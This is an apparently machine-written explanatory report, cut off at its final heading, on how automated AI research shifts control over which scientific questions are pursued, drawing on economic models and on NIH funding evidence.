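# Who Chooses the Research Questions When AI Does the Research

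## How research questions are chosen, and what automation changes

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, an organization or a society puts effort into, and their order of priority. In modern science no single body sets it. Scientists follow their curiosity, colleagues judge which results count, governments and foundations fund some topics and not others, and firms look for knowledge they can profit from. These arrangements developed when people did the research. In automated research, AI systems do most of the reading, proving, coding, experimenting, analyzing and writing that follow the choice of a question. Who chooses the question is a separate matter and the subject of this report.

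### One project, step by step

It is unusually easy to follow how research questions were chosen in a 2026 project at Purdue University, because its two researchers documented their procedure and published examples of their instructions. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents (language models that run in a loop and can use tools) a field to work in, access to its literature, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. One field was mixed-integer nonlinear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers and costs do not rise in straight lines.

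The two researchers chose the area, which covered their own specialty and fields that colleagues in their department work on. Within it, the agents formulated questions, selected the ones worth pursuing, and did the work, with a fresh agent reviewing each result. The researchers then decided what to report, because their subscriptions, which totaled $800 a month, had usage limits, and they roughly estimated that turning results into a paper used more of the allowance than getting the results. They picked from the agents' own lists of candidate papers. This one area yielded fourteen full drafts, including a disproof of a published conjecture, and a computer has checked that disproof step by step.

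A single sentence naming the research area can strongly influence which question an AI chooses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which people described the area in one or two sentences and left the question to the AI. In earlier development runs, when the area was computer science, the same model studied computer caches and document retrieval. After one sentence was changed, it studied societal problems.

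In ordinary research, different people take the same steps, depending on who employs the scientist and who pays for the work. The table shows the usual pattern alongside the Purdue project.

| Step | University scientist | Grant-funded laboratory | Company | Purdue agent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an area | The scientist, within the specialty the department hired for | The funder's program, then the head of the laboratory | Management | The two researchers |
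| Formulating a question | The scientist | The head of the laboratory, in a grant application | Research managers and staff scientists | The agents |
| Selecting among candidates | The scientist, with an eye on what colleagues respect | Expert reviewers and the funder | Management, when it sets budgets | The agents |
| Doing the work | The scientist and students | Students, junior researchers, technicians | Staff | The agents |
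| Deciding what to report | The scientist, then journal referees | The head of the laboratory, then referees | Management, which may keep results secret | The two researchers |

The authority to decide which question a project pursues, and by what method, is a control right. Real projects divide it less cleanly than a table can show. People who carry out research also change its questions when the work surprises them. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. Because of this mismatch, Shockley returned to the underlying physics, and the resulting theory led to a Nobel Prize. When AI agents do the work, they are the ones who encounter such surprises, and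 whether anyone follows up depends on what their instructions allow.

### Four influences on the agenda

Curiosity mostly influences which questions scientists choose. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) described scientists as looking for the problem that best holds their attention, one neither too hard nor too easy for them. Many accept lower pay for the freedom to make this choice. Economists can measure this difference in pay, which this report calls the freedom discount.

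Communities of peers decide what a good question is. They fill university posts, referee papers and advise on grants, and Polanyi listed the standards they apply: a result must be plausible, it must have scientific value (accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, an interesting subject), and it should be original. Scientists have to conform to meet the first two standards, but they also have reason to dissent because originality is rewarded. Peers can also end a line of research by ignoring it. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments on hydrogen atoms that, if sound, would have mattered more than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but didn't believe them and never bothered to repeat them, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by this.

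Funders act at an earlier step, the choice of research area. They can make a whole field cheap to enter, as the US government is doing for energy and materials research with its Genesis Mission, a program that connects AI systems to the national laboratories. In a company, markets influence every step, from choosing an area to deciding whether to publish. A firm pays for research on a question when it expects to keep enough of the answer's value. The degree to which a payer can keep that value is called appropriability.

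### Freedom, planning, and who pays for basic research

People have long disagreed about how far anyone should steer science toward social needs. In *The Social Function of Science*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, disease and war persisted because of outdated political and economic systems, and that a science conscious of its purpose should work to remove them. Bernal was a Marxist and expected a socialized, integrated world organization of science. He made the argument at book length a year later. According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, the book and a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union drew Polanyi into the debate.

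Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone fails, because few of any one helper's pieces fit together. The helpers do far better working in sight of one another, so that each can watch for openings created by the others' pieces. He argued that scientists coordinate this way through published results, and that a single director would reduce the group to the abilities of one mind. He also held that nobody can aim science at a use, because nobody can foresee its uses. On a BBC program in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked about technical applications of relativity and could not think of any, only months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

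Polanyi's evidence against planning is weaker than his argument. His main example is an attempt in 1945 and 1946 by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects for universities to take up. The lists were vague and the universities mostly ignored them. But the committees had no money to offer and no say over appointments, so their failure is weak evidence about what a funder with a large budget could do. Polanyi also excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and Nelson points out that most modern research, even in universities, is in fields defined by practical problems, such as oncology or materials science. Bernal and Polanyi were therefore partly talking about different kinds of work.

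The jigsaw argument assumes that many people each choose independently which piece to work on, and automation puts that assumption in doubt. A person who directs a thousand agents and lets them pick their own pieces is not limited by a single mind. But if the agents all run on the same model, they may look at the puzzle in much the same way.

Economists approached the research agenda through funding and asked whether competing firms would pay for enough research. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that they would not, for three reasons. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure because insurance would reduce the effort to succeed. Its results are hard to own because a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Finally, information costs almost nothing to reuse,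 so society gains most when it is free, but then its producer earns nothing from it.

Good patents would not fully solve this. Arrow considered an invention that cuts the unit cost of a good from *c* to *c′* in a competitive industry, where the price was *c*. The inventor charges producers a royalty on each unit. If the invention is modest, the most profitable royalty is the entire saving, *c* − *c′*. The price stays at *c*, the industry sells the same quantity *x* as before, and the inventor collects (*c* − *c′*)*x*, the invention's entire benefit. If the invention is drastic, the most profitable royalty brings the price below *c*, so buyers gain too, and the inventor receives none of their gain. An invention's total benefit can therefore exceed its cost even though whoever funded it loses money. Arrow tentatively took this as a bias against major inventions.

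The shortfall is worst for basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, and this leads a second inventor to test related metals, the first discoverer will probably never be paid for contributing to the second discovery. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system have to finance such work. Nelson had made a similar argument in a 1959 paper, adding that universities and public laboratories suit basic research better than firms do because they are more willing to publish. In 2006, Nelson still accepted most of this but thought it one-sided to explain universities as a remedy for market failure, since they have traditions and purposes of their own.

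Following Arrow's argument, this report calls a question unfunded if its answer would be valuable but nobody has a sufficient private reason to pay for it. Some questions about preventing harm from AI systems may be unfunded in this sense.

### What agents can do in late 2026

In fields where the work happens on a computer, agents can now do most of the research labor. The Purdue runs produced material for 45 papers in five theoretical areas within a few weeks, 22 of them drafted in full, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In machine learning, Google's *ScientistTwo* (2026) completes a full research cycle in two to three days on average. Gusev and Bernal Neira put its cost at about $3,800 per problem and report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases. Agents are also improving quickly. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70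 tasks from real research workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% and the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 65%. AI systems also proved long-open results in mathematics during 2026. Automation is less advanced in laboratory science. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, finds that machines can handle the separate components of science, including robot-run experiments, and that the remaining problem is combining them. The Purdue agents proposed eight experimental programs in catalysis, but nobody has run them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool that augments scientists and human judgment as indispensable. That view fits catalysis better than it now fits optimization theory.

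Several things remain scarce, including computing power, which replaces salaries as the main cost. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that because every model call and simulation costs money, agents have to select among ideas long before a laboratory is involved. Laboratory time is even scarcer, and experts decided which of the biomedical hypotheses ranked by Google's Co-Scientist system would get it. Data also limit the choice, and the agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* drifted toward a small set of well-documented public sources. People also need time to check results, and the owners of the Purdue output estimate that checking it takes months. Researchers disagree about judgment in choosing problems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) holds that selecting a problem differs in kind from solving one,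 and King still rates people as better at spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason to expect that advantage to last. Delegation may also weaken it. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) relays a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that handing questions to AI makes it harder for people to tell which problems in a field are hard, and so to find the few far-reaching ones.

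### Control, range and amount

In debates about automated research, people tend to conflate three issues: who has the right to choose the questions, whether the range of questions narrows, and whether the total amount of research grows.

Of automation's effects, the increase in the amount of research is the least in doubt. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) estimates the gain with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 90% of scientific labor is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, the overall speedup can't exceed ten, however large *s* is. Making the routine work ten times faster gives a speedup of a little over five, which would still be very large. The 10% is an assumption, and the Purdue agents' ability to choose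 their own problems suggests that the share reserved for people can shrink.

Research can grow in volume while covering a narrower range of questions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) examined 219,655 research ideas from AI agents across 12 broad fields and found that they did not substantially expand the frontier. Human control does not guarantee variety either. In the five runs where people set the area and the AI formulated the question, the agents concentrated on the same few data sources. Conversely, a funder that takes the choice away from scientists and spends on a disease they had neglected leaves fewer people in control but widens the range of questions studied, and Bernal hoped for something like this.

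### Two expectations

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, expects control to pass to whoever builds and pays for the infrastructure. Governments and industrial partners set the priorities of a large AI research system. Once such systems dominate, questions outside those priorities are slower to answer, harder to notice and harder to fund, even though nobody has banned them. Jeannot relies on structural reasoning and one large program, so the claim needs testing, but the mechanism behind it is clear. A funder who wants scientists to take up a new topic has to persuade people who spent years on another one, and has to provide the money, time and new skills they need to switch. Scientists can refuse, or quietly carry on with what interests them. The Purdue procedure, by contrast, moved from optimization to thermodynamics with a new description of the field and a different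 set of tools.

The opposite expectation is that cheap research labor will let many more people pursue their own questions. Jeannot lists this among the benefits, since non-specialists can now produce scientific results. Gusev and Bernal Neira's project needed two people, one computer and a few subscriptions, and they report that the price of a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. They also suggest that cheaper results may increase the demand for research, much as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. On this view, a curious person with a modest budget may be able to pursue a question that has no funding.

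How automation changes the choice of questions depends largely on what limits the funder. Someone who could not afford to research a question may well pursue it once the price falls. But an organization with a fixed budget and a long list of profitable questions ranks them by value per dollar, and if automation makes every question cheaper by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. The organization funds more of the questions on its list, but those with no private payoff remain at the bottom.

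Both expectations could hold at different scales. Anyone could pursue ordinary questions, while only those able to spend millions of dollars on a single run could pursue the hardest ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira lean toward this view. They think nobody can control how fast agents produce results, but that whoever chooses the problems for the largest runs will set a field's agenda. The two expectations still lead to different predictions. If control follows payment, research topics should track spending more closely as people stop doing the work. If cheap labor spreads control, more people should be choosing questions, including a fair number that no large funder would have picked.

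## What economic models predict

If whoever pays for research will control it once machines do the work, something must have limited funders' control until now. One possible limit is scientists' wages. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a model in which scientists like to choose their own questions, so employers must pay them more to give up that choice. Nelson and Arrow had justified public support for research on the grounds that knowledge is hard to own. Aghion and colleagues assumed that companies can own ideas at every stage, and found that universities would still be worth having.

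### What it costs to give scientists orders

In the model, an idea must pass through *k* successive stages of research before it becomes a product worth *V*. At each stage, scientists can use one of two strategies. The practical strategy moves the idea to the next stage with probability *p*. The alternative strategy never does, and represents whatever else the scientists might find more interesting. Nobody knows beforehand which strategy they will prefer, because that depends on what the work turns out to involve, but they prefer the practical one with probability α. Scientists could earn *R* in another job. They will do research for *R* if they can follow their preference, but they suffer a disutility of *z* if someone makes them use the other strategy.

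A university lets its scientists choose their strategy, so it pays *R*. A company always orders the practical strategy. Its scientists know that they will dislike the order with probability 1 − α, so they ask for *R* + (1 − α)*z* before they sign. The difference, (1 − α)*z*, is the freedom discount. A company can't get the discount by promising freedom, because once the scientists have arrived, the owner profits from breaking the promise, for example by buying equipment that suits only the practical work. A university's promise is easier to believe because its administrators' pay does not depend on profits, so they have little reason to direct the scientists' work.

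Let *N* be the value of reaching the next stage, which at the last stage is simply *V*. A scientist yields *pN* − *R* − (1 − α)*z* on average at a company and α*pN* − *R* at a university. The two arrangements differ only when the scientist would rather do something other than practical work. The company then gets practical work worth *pN* that the university doesn't, but pays *z* for it. Directing the scientist is therefore better exactly when *pN* > *z*.

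*N* is smaller at earlier stages, because more chances of failure and more wage bills lie between them and the product. Research should therefore start in universities and move to companies only once, when *pN* exceeds *z*. This holds even if some stages are much harder than others. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten stages. At the last stage, wages hardly matter, and the owner wants every scientist working on the project. If the chance that the last nine stages will all succeed is one in a thousand, success at the first stage is worth about $10 million, so whether a scientist costs $200,000 or $100,000 a year matters a good deal.

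To illustrate the switch, let *p* = 0.5, *V* = 20, *R* = 1, *z* = 4 and α = 0.6. A company then pays 2.6 per scientist and a university pays 1.

| Stage | Value of success (*N*) | Payoff at a company | Payoff at a university | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 | 7.40 | 5.00 | Company |
| One before | 7.40 | 1.10 | 1.22 | University |
| Two before | 1.22 | −1.99 | −0.63 | Neither |

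In this example, a company could also have run the second-to-last stage itself, with a slightly worse result. If the product is worth 15 instead of 20, the last stage is worth 4.9. A company that started one stage earlier would then lose 0.15 on average, while a university would gain 0.47, so without universities nobody would begin.

Higher wages also lead companies to hire fewer people. In another of Aghion and colleagues' examples, several scientists can try the same stage independently, and academic labor costs nothing. A line of research with eight stages has a 7.8% chance of success if universities do the first three. If a company buys the idea after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company assigns only about two scientists to the second stage.

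### How large the freedom discount is

The evidence for *z* comes from the job market. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared different job offers made to the same young biologists, so differences in ability could not explain the gap in pay. Salaries were roughly 20 to 30% lower in offers that let scientists pursue some of their own research or encouraged them to publish. The gap also appeared when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities.

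That premium is smaller than the theory seems to need. In the worked example, the company pays 160% more than the university. Universities can start a line of research earlier than any company only if α*z* exceeds *R*. With a premium of 25%, α must exceed 1/1.25, or 0.8. The case for universities would then require scientists to want, more than four times out of five, what a company would have ordered. That may be true in some applied fields.

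Aghion and colleagues give reasons to think that the wage gap understates the cost of direction. Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Others might refuse to work under direction at any salary, so only a university could hire them. Companies also have to pay supervisors, whose wages the basic model leaves out. These points are reasonable, but they don't establish the value of *z*. Scientists do accept lower pay for freedom, though it is less certain how much this affects where research happens.

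### Setting *z* to zero

An AI system doesn't have to be paid extra to work on a question someone else chose. The model can therefore be adapted to automated research by setting *z* to zero and replacing the wage with a computing cost *c* per stage. Aghion and colleagues wrote about people, and extending their model to AI is this report's inference. Directed research now yields *pN* − *c* and free research yields α*pN* − *c*. Directed research yields more at every stage that has any value to the payer, provided that agents left to themselves would sometimes do something else.

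The table uses the same example and shows what a line of research is worth when a given number of stages still lie ahead.

| Stages still to complete | People, in the better institution | Directed AI, cost 1 per stage | Directed AI, cost 0.1 per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 3.50 | 4.85 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 4 | not viable | −0.63 | 1.06 |
| 5 | not viable | not viable | 0.43 |
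| 6 | not viable | not viable | 0.12 |
| 7 | not viable | not viable | −0.04 |

Universities lose their cost advantage in this case because they no longer get a freedom discount. But the companies that take over can afford to start much further from a product, so commercial control need not mean a shorter horizon. Two stages were viable with human researchers. Three are viable with AI that costs as much as an academic, and six with AI at a tenth of that price. The gain is limited because each extra stage halves the chance of reaching the product. Another tenfold fall in cost would add only three more stages, or about one if each stage had a one-in-ten chance of success.

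Gusev and Bernal Neira think academic institutions will have to decide deliberately to pay for human researchers, because they won't if they consider only cost. They expect theorists to be affected first, but they warn experimental scientists not to wait for automated laboratories before preparing. Nelson and Arrow's argument for public funding of basic research still holds, since it never depended on academics being cheap, but it doesn't address who should choose the questions.

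However low the cost, a payer will not fund a question whose answer is worth nothing to them, because with *V* = 0 they lose *c*. Curious scientists did sometimes work on such questions. In the example, every university stage carries a 40% chance that the scientists will work on something other than what the payer wanted. In the basic model this work is wasted, because Aghion and colleagues assume that it leads nowhere. In real universities, some of it goes to unfunded questions. Directed AI eliminates all of this alternative work, whether or not it is useful.

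### What might preserve undirected research

This argument depends heavily on who pays. Aghion and colleagues assume that scientists have no money of their own and can do research only if someone hires them. Cheap research labor weakens that assumption. *HLER* (2026) describes a system of AI agents, working under human oversight, that produced complete economics manuscripts for an average of $0.80 to $1.50 per run, in 14 runs on three datasets. The manuscripts may not be sound, and someone still has to check them. But a person who would simply enjoy knowing an answer is also a payer with *V* above zero, and that enjoyment may be reason enough to pay a dollar or two per attempt.

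Automation may also leave some curious scientists in charge. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) describes teams in which a principal investigator sets the direction and judges the results, while colleagues handle the experiments, programming, data collection and proofs. AI is taking over a growing share of their tasks. As it does, *z* disappears for people who mostly carried out someone else's plan anyway, while the investigator keeps his or her preferences and gains much more help. The model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which productivity gains depend partly on how many scientists are expert in using AI, also leaves people in the investigator's position. This arrangement lasts only while someone is willing to employ the investigator.

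Computing power is harder to protect from profitable uses than a scientist's time was. A geometer can't easily spend the afternoon designing drugs, so a university gives up little by letting the geometer do geometry, but a computer can switch from geometry to drug design at once. Suppose that a research run costs 0.1 in electricity and fees but displaces a project that would have earned 0.9. That forgone profit is the opportunity cost of compute, and it brings the run's full cost to 1. In the example, the owner can then afford three stages instead of six. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI scientists will themselves need to judge whether a hypothesis is worth its cost, given the alternatives. An agent that did this well, by its owner's standards, would drop an unprofitable question without being told to.

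King suggests that funders treat computing, data and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes. A committee that allots telescope time does not have to consider how much money those hours could earn elsewhere, but it must still reject some applicants, so it also helps choose which questions are researched.

The cost of a stage is also easy to underestimate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system that beats its rivals by using far more computing doesn't necessarily have a better research method. It cites tests in which web agents with added skill and memory modules rarely beat a plain agent with the same total budget. A realistic value of *c* includes failed runs and checking, which reduces the number of viable stages again.

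Owners may also grant freedom on purpose. Google and the manufacturer 3M have let some employees spend one day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues explain such policies by the cost to an owner of finding out which strategy is practical. An owner who can become informed with probability λ, at a cost of θλ²/2, will choose λ = (1 − α)*pN*/θ. The owner therefore watches more closely when the next stage is more valuable. In the example where AI costs 1 and θ = 10, the owner learns enough to intervene in 40% of projects at the last stage but only about 12% one stage earlier.

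This explanation also applies to machines, because it depends on the owner's attention and not on the researcher's feelings. Someone who runs a thousand agents can't check every choice the agents make, and the two Purdue researchers let their agents choose most of the questions. But AI can also supervise agents. If that makes θ fall along with the cost of research, owners will step in more often. Unsupervised agents will help with unfunded questions only if their training or instructions happen to lead them to.

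The best economic argument for leaving researchers alone is that their detours sometimes start new fields. In what Aghion and colleagues call the branching version of the model, the alternative strategy can open up new lines of research, whose expected value we can call *B*. Direction is then better only when *pN* > *z* + *B*, so freedom can be worth having even when *z* is zero.

Companies in this version ignore *B* because the new lines start too far from a product to be profitable at company wages. As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core line of business between its early business plan and its third year as a public company. Cheap AI would make some of these lines profitable. The two-stage line with a prize of 15 loses a company 0.15 when it has to hire people, but earns it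 2.25 with AI at a cost of 1. A well-run company might therefore let some agents explore new lines because it expected to sell part of what they found, but it would still see work on a question without buyers as a loss.

### Working to the AI

An AI tool can also change the research agenda without doing any research. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) considers a tool that fills the gaps between known results for people who apply science, such as doctors choosing a dose. Scientists still choose their own questions, but they care how useful their discoveries are, and the tool changes which discoveries are most useful.

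Gans extends a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which questions lie along a line and neighboring questions tend to have similar answers. If researchers know a drug's effect at 10 and 50 milligrams, they can guess its effect at 30, but guesses become less certain farther from the nearest known dose. People act on a guess only if its variance is no greater than *q*. A discovery at distance *d* beyond the frontier of knowledge is worth *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for distances up to 3*q*. The first term is the new ground it opens up, and the second is what people lose because they still have to guess the answers between the frontier and the discovery. Gans adds an AI tool that answers every question perfectly in any gap no longer than its range and is no help in longer gaps, so a discovery within that range is worth the full *d*.

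Suppose research costs almost nothing and *q* is 10. Without AI, scientists do best at a distance of 30, where a discovery is worth 15. If the AI tool has a range of 10, staying within that range is worth only 10, so they ignore the tool. If its range is 20, a discovery at distance 20 is worth 20, so they go 20 instead of 30. Gans calls this "working to the AI". They go further than they would have without the tool only when its range passes 30. As the range grows, novelty stays the same at first, then drops, then recovers and rises. When research is more expensive, the thresholds move, and the phase in which novelty drops may disappear.

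Gans regards the shorter steps as an efficiency gain because users get perfect answers throughout the gap. That is right for today's users, but even without AI, scientists in this model take shorter steps than society would want because they ignore how a bold discovery helps later researchers. A planner who counted those benefits would switch to the shorter step at a higher level of AI capability than scientists do. Between those two levels, scientists have switched too soon. Above the higher level, scientists and the planner choose the same distance.

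The premise that AI only fills gaps no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems have proved results that people had failed to reach for decades. It is much closer to true of prediction tools trained on measurements, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In another version of the paper, Gans considers AI that scientists use themselves and finds that it steers them toward established areas by making work there easier. Gans also worries that if scientists learn from decision-makers' AI tools which questions people ask most, they may crowd into those questions and neglect the rest. A company that decides what data such a tool learns from could therefore shift a field's research agenda without employing or funding anyone in it.

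### Races, crowding and the distant future

Competing payers can distort the research agenda even if each of them chooses sensibly. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two ways this happens. Firms race toward easy projects that are worth less than harder ones, because a rival may finish them first. They also take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. A policy to correct this would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes reward only what someone invents, so they may fail to encourage the right work. Automated research might help, because agents that list candidate questions before picking one, as those at Purdue did, leave a record of what they passed over.

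*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that crowding occurs even when inventors receive everything their work is worth to society. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 0.4, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 0.5. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects to earn half of 0.5 × 3, or 0.75, much of it at the other's expense. Switching to the other problem would bring only 0.4, so neither switches, and their total expected output is 1.5 instead of the 1.6 they would produce by splitting up.

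In a larger version of this model, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20% more value than the market does. Hopenhayn and Squintani think losses over time can be far greater. When one team solves a problem, its rivals have to spend resources moving to another. Competitors also have no reason to save a good problem for later, even though it would keep its value. Patents don't help because they give rights only to solutions, so nobody owns an open problem.

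Automation should reduce the loss from switching, since agents are easy to redirect. Whether it reduces crowding depends on who owns the agents. An owner who controlled both researchers in the example would assign one to each problem, because that yields 1.6 rather than 1.5. Putting more of the research under one owner could therefore broaden the agenda, but it would not help every neglected question. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a 2019 model by Moraga-González and two coauthors in which a merger makes firms less inclined to crowd into the most profitable project, but they still neglect the one that society needs more.

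Competition also favors current technologies over future ones, which gives curious scientists a definite economic role. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) models a scientist who divides time between a technology that people use now, such as gasoline cars, and one that may replace it later, such as electric cars. Improving the current technology pays at once, but improving the future one pays only if that technology takes over and nobody has built something better in the meantime. Society benefits from later improvements that build on the scientist's work, but the scientist doesn't, because later inventors usually owe no royalties.

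This bias can be strong. In an illustrative example, the chance of a useful improvement rises with the square root of the time spent on it, each improvement raises quality by 50%, and the future technology has a 50% chance of taking over. If there is also a 50% chance that someone soon improves on the scientist's work, a scientist who maximizes income spends about 4% of the available time on the future technology, while the best share for society is about 13%. If the chance of being overtaken rises to 90%, as it might with very fast automated research, the scientist's share falls to about 0.2%, while the best share for society rises to 15%.

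Acemoglu finds a partial remedy in scientists who don't maximize income. Some have unusual skills, some expect the switch sooner than others do, and some just like the neglected subject. AI agents that all followed the same profit estimate would remove this remedy just as faster research made it more valuable.

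## How far funders have been able to redirect scientists

In economic models, a payer can buy the direction of research. For human scientists, the most direct estimate of the price comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency. Scientists can propose their own projects to NIH or answer a targeted call. In a targeted call, the agency sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumors in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic.

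NIH staff told Myers that the calls have both political and scientific origins. Members of Congress request research on particular diseases, and staff look for areas where the agency has no active grants. Calls often combine the two. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for research on dangerous pathogens.

### The price of a small change of topic

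Myers first had to measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. He used a formula developed for finding related articles in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. It gives each topic in a document a weight of λ × √(1/*f*), where λ rises with the number of times the document mentions the topic and *f* is the topic's frequency in the literature. The formula then multiplies two documents' weights for each topic and adds up the products to get a similarity score. If λ is the same, a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer therefore adds a hundred times as much to the score.

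About 140,000 scientists could have answered the calls, which gave Myers 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. On average, a scientist had a 0.055% chance of answering a given call (about 1 in 1,800). In one version of his model, that chance rose by 0.175 percentage points if the call was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's earlier work, but by only 0.041 points if it offered one standard deviation more money. The scientists closest to a topic dominated the response. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

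A call for proposals that offers more money also attracts more competitors, which partly masks the money's effect on scientists' choices. Myers corrected for this by using scientists' earlier work to predict how many competitors each should have expected. Without the correction, money seems to matter even less.

From these choices, he estimated that scientists would need about four times as much expected grant funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their earlier work. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a later summary by Myers, estimates that a 30% change would cost roughly $4 million, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types.

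The change is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away and about average for NIH applicants. It would take the fourfold increase to make the virologist indifferent between these two projects.

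This estimate may be too high, because staff aim many calls at neglected areas, and scientists may avoid those areas for reasons other than distance, such as that the questions look unpromising. Congress's influence may bias the estimate downward, since lobbying for research on a disease tends to be stronger where there are good scientific opportunities, and scientists would take up those topics more readily.

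Award sizes provide a separate check. If scientists could change topics without difficulty, they would enter whichever competition paid better until the expected rewards were equal. Instead, winners of targeted grants received 8 to 22% more than winners of comparable open grants, depending on the comparison. This difference is much smaller than a fourfold increase, but most of the scientists who answered calls were already working close to the topic.

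### What winners did with the money

Scientists might take the money without changing what they study. To test this, Myers compared applicants who won funding with applicants who didn't, but whose proposals were equally good. He could do this because NIH reviewers score applications by scientific field, while the money comes from institutes that mostly specialize in a disease. Of two proposals with the same score, one may fail only because its institute has a tighter budget that year. He examined 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 open ones.

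Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. ACSH, a US science advocacy group, puts the increase in publications at 16 to 24% in its account of an earlier version of the study. Targeting did not noticeably harm quality. With the fullest set of controls, winning either type of grant raised the average impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited) of the journals scientists published in by about 7%.

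However, both the extra output and the change of direction faded after four to five years, about as long as these grants usually last, and many of the scientists went back to their earlier interests. Myers thinks a lasting change would probably take much more money. Targeted calls may still be good value, because they seem to attract more productive scientists, and he estimates that this may more than offset their extra cost.

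### What a switch costs, and what AI changes

Myers did not break down the $4 million total, but he describes what probably goes into it. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists have specialized knowledge that is less useful elsewhere, and their colleagues influence what they work on. Scientists also have their own preferences, which are the source of the freedom discount.

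The careers of scientists who do move give some idea of the skill and reputation they lose. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has, which they call the "pivot penalty". Their main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). After a large move, scientists had more trouble getting published, received fewer citations and were less likely to write a paper that ranked in the most-cited 5%. This was true even of research on COVID-19, where papers generally did well because demand was so high. It isn't possible to tell from citations whether newcomers did weaker work or readers ignored unfamiliar names. Scientists whose old line of research was failing may also have been more likely to move.

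AI systems avoid some of these costs. Nobody has to compensate an agent for giving up a favorite subject, and a single model is trained in many fields. But an agent that plans experiments on viruses needs the same instruments as a person does, so the savings should be largest in mathematics, computer science and other research done entirely on computers. Reputation also still matters, because journals and funders judge the people who submit the work. Those in catalysis may be skeptical of a group known for optimization theory, even if its agents are excellent at chemistry.

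We can reasonably infer that a given sum will steer automated research further than it steers people. If, purely for illustration, AI halved the switching cost, a 30% change would cost about $2 million instead of $4 million. That is roughly the average total value of the grants Myers studied. His data cover academic biomedical scientists in the 2000s and include only whether they applied, so he could not tell whether those who didn't apply lacked the skill or the interest.

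Cheap research labor could also weaken funders' influence over what scientists study. Scientists answer calls for proposals because their laboratories need money, and a researcher who can complete a project with a few AI subscriptions may ignore those calls.

A funder could also pay scientists to retrain. Myers knew of no major agency that gives grants simply for changing a laboratory's focus, which surprised him given how much switching costs. NIH has a related award, but it offers only $40,000 to people who often hold grants worth millions, according to the Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH*. That piece proposes substantial "field-shift" grants, combined with a temporary ban on writing or reviewing grants in the scientist's old field. AI tools that teach newcomers or do the unfamiliar parts of the work might make such grants cheaper, and the scientist would still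 choose the new field.

### Grants that leave the choice to scientists

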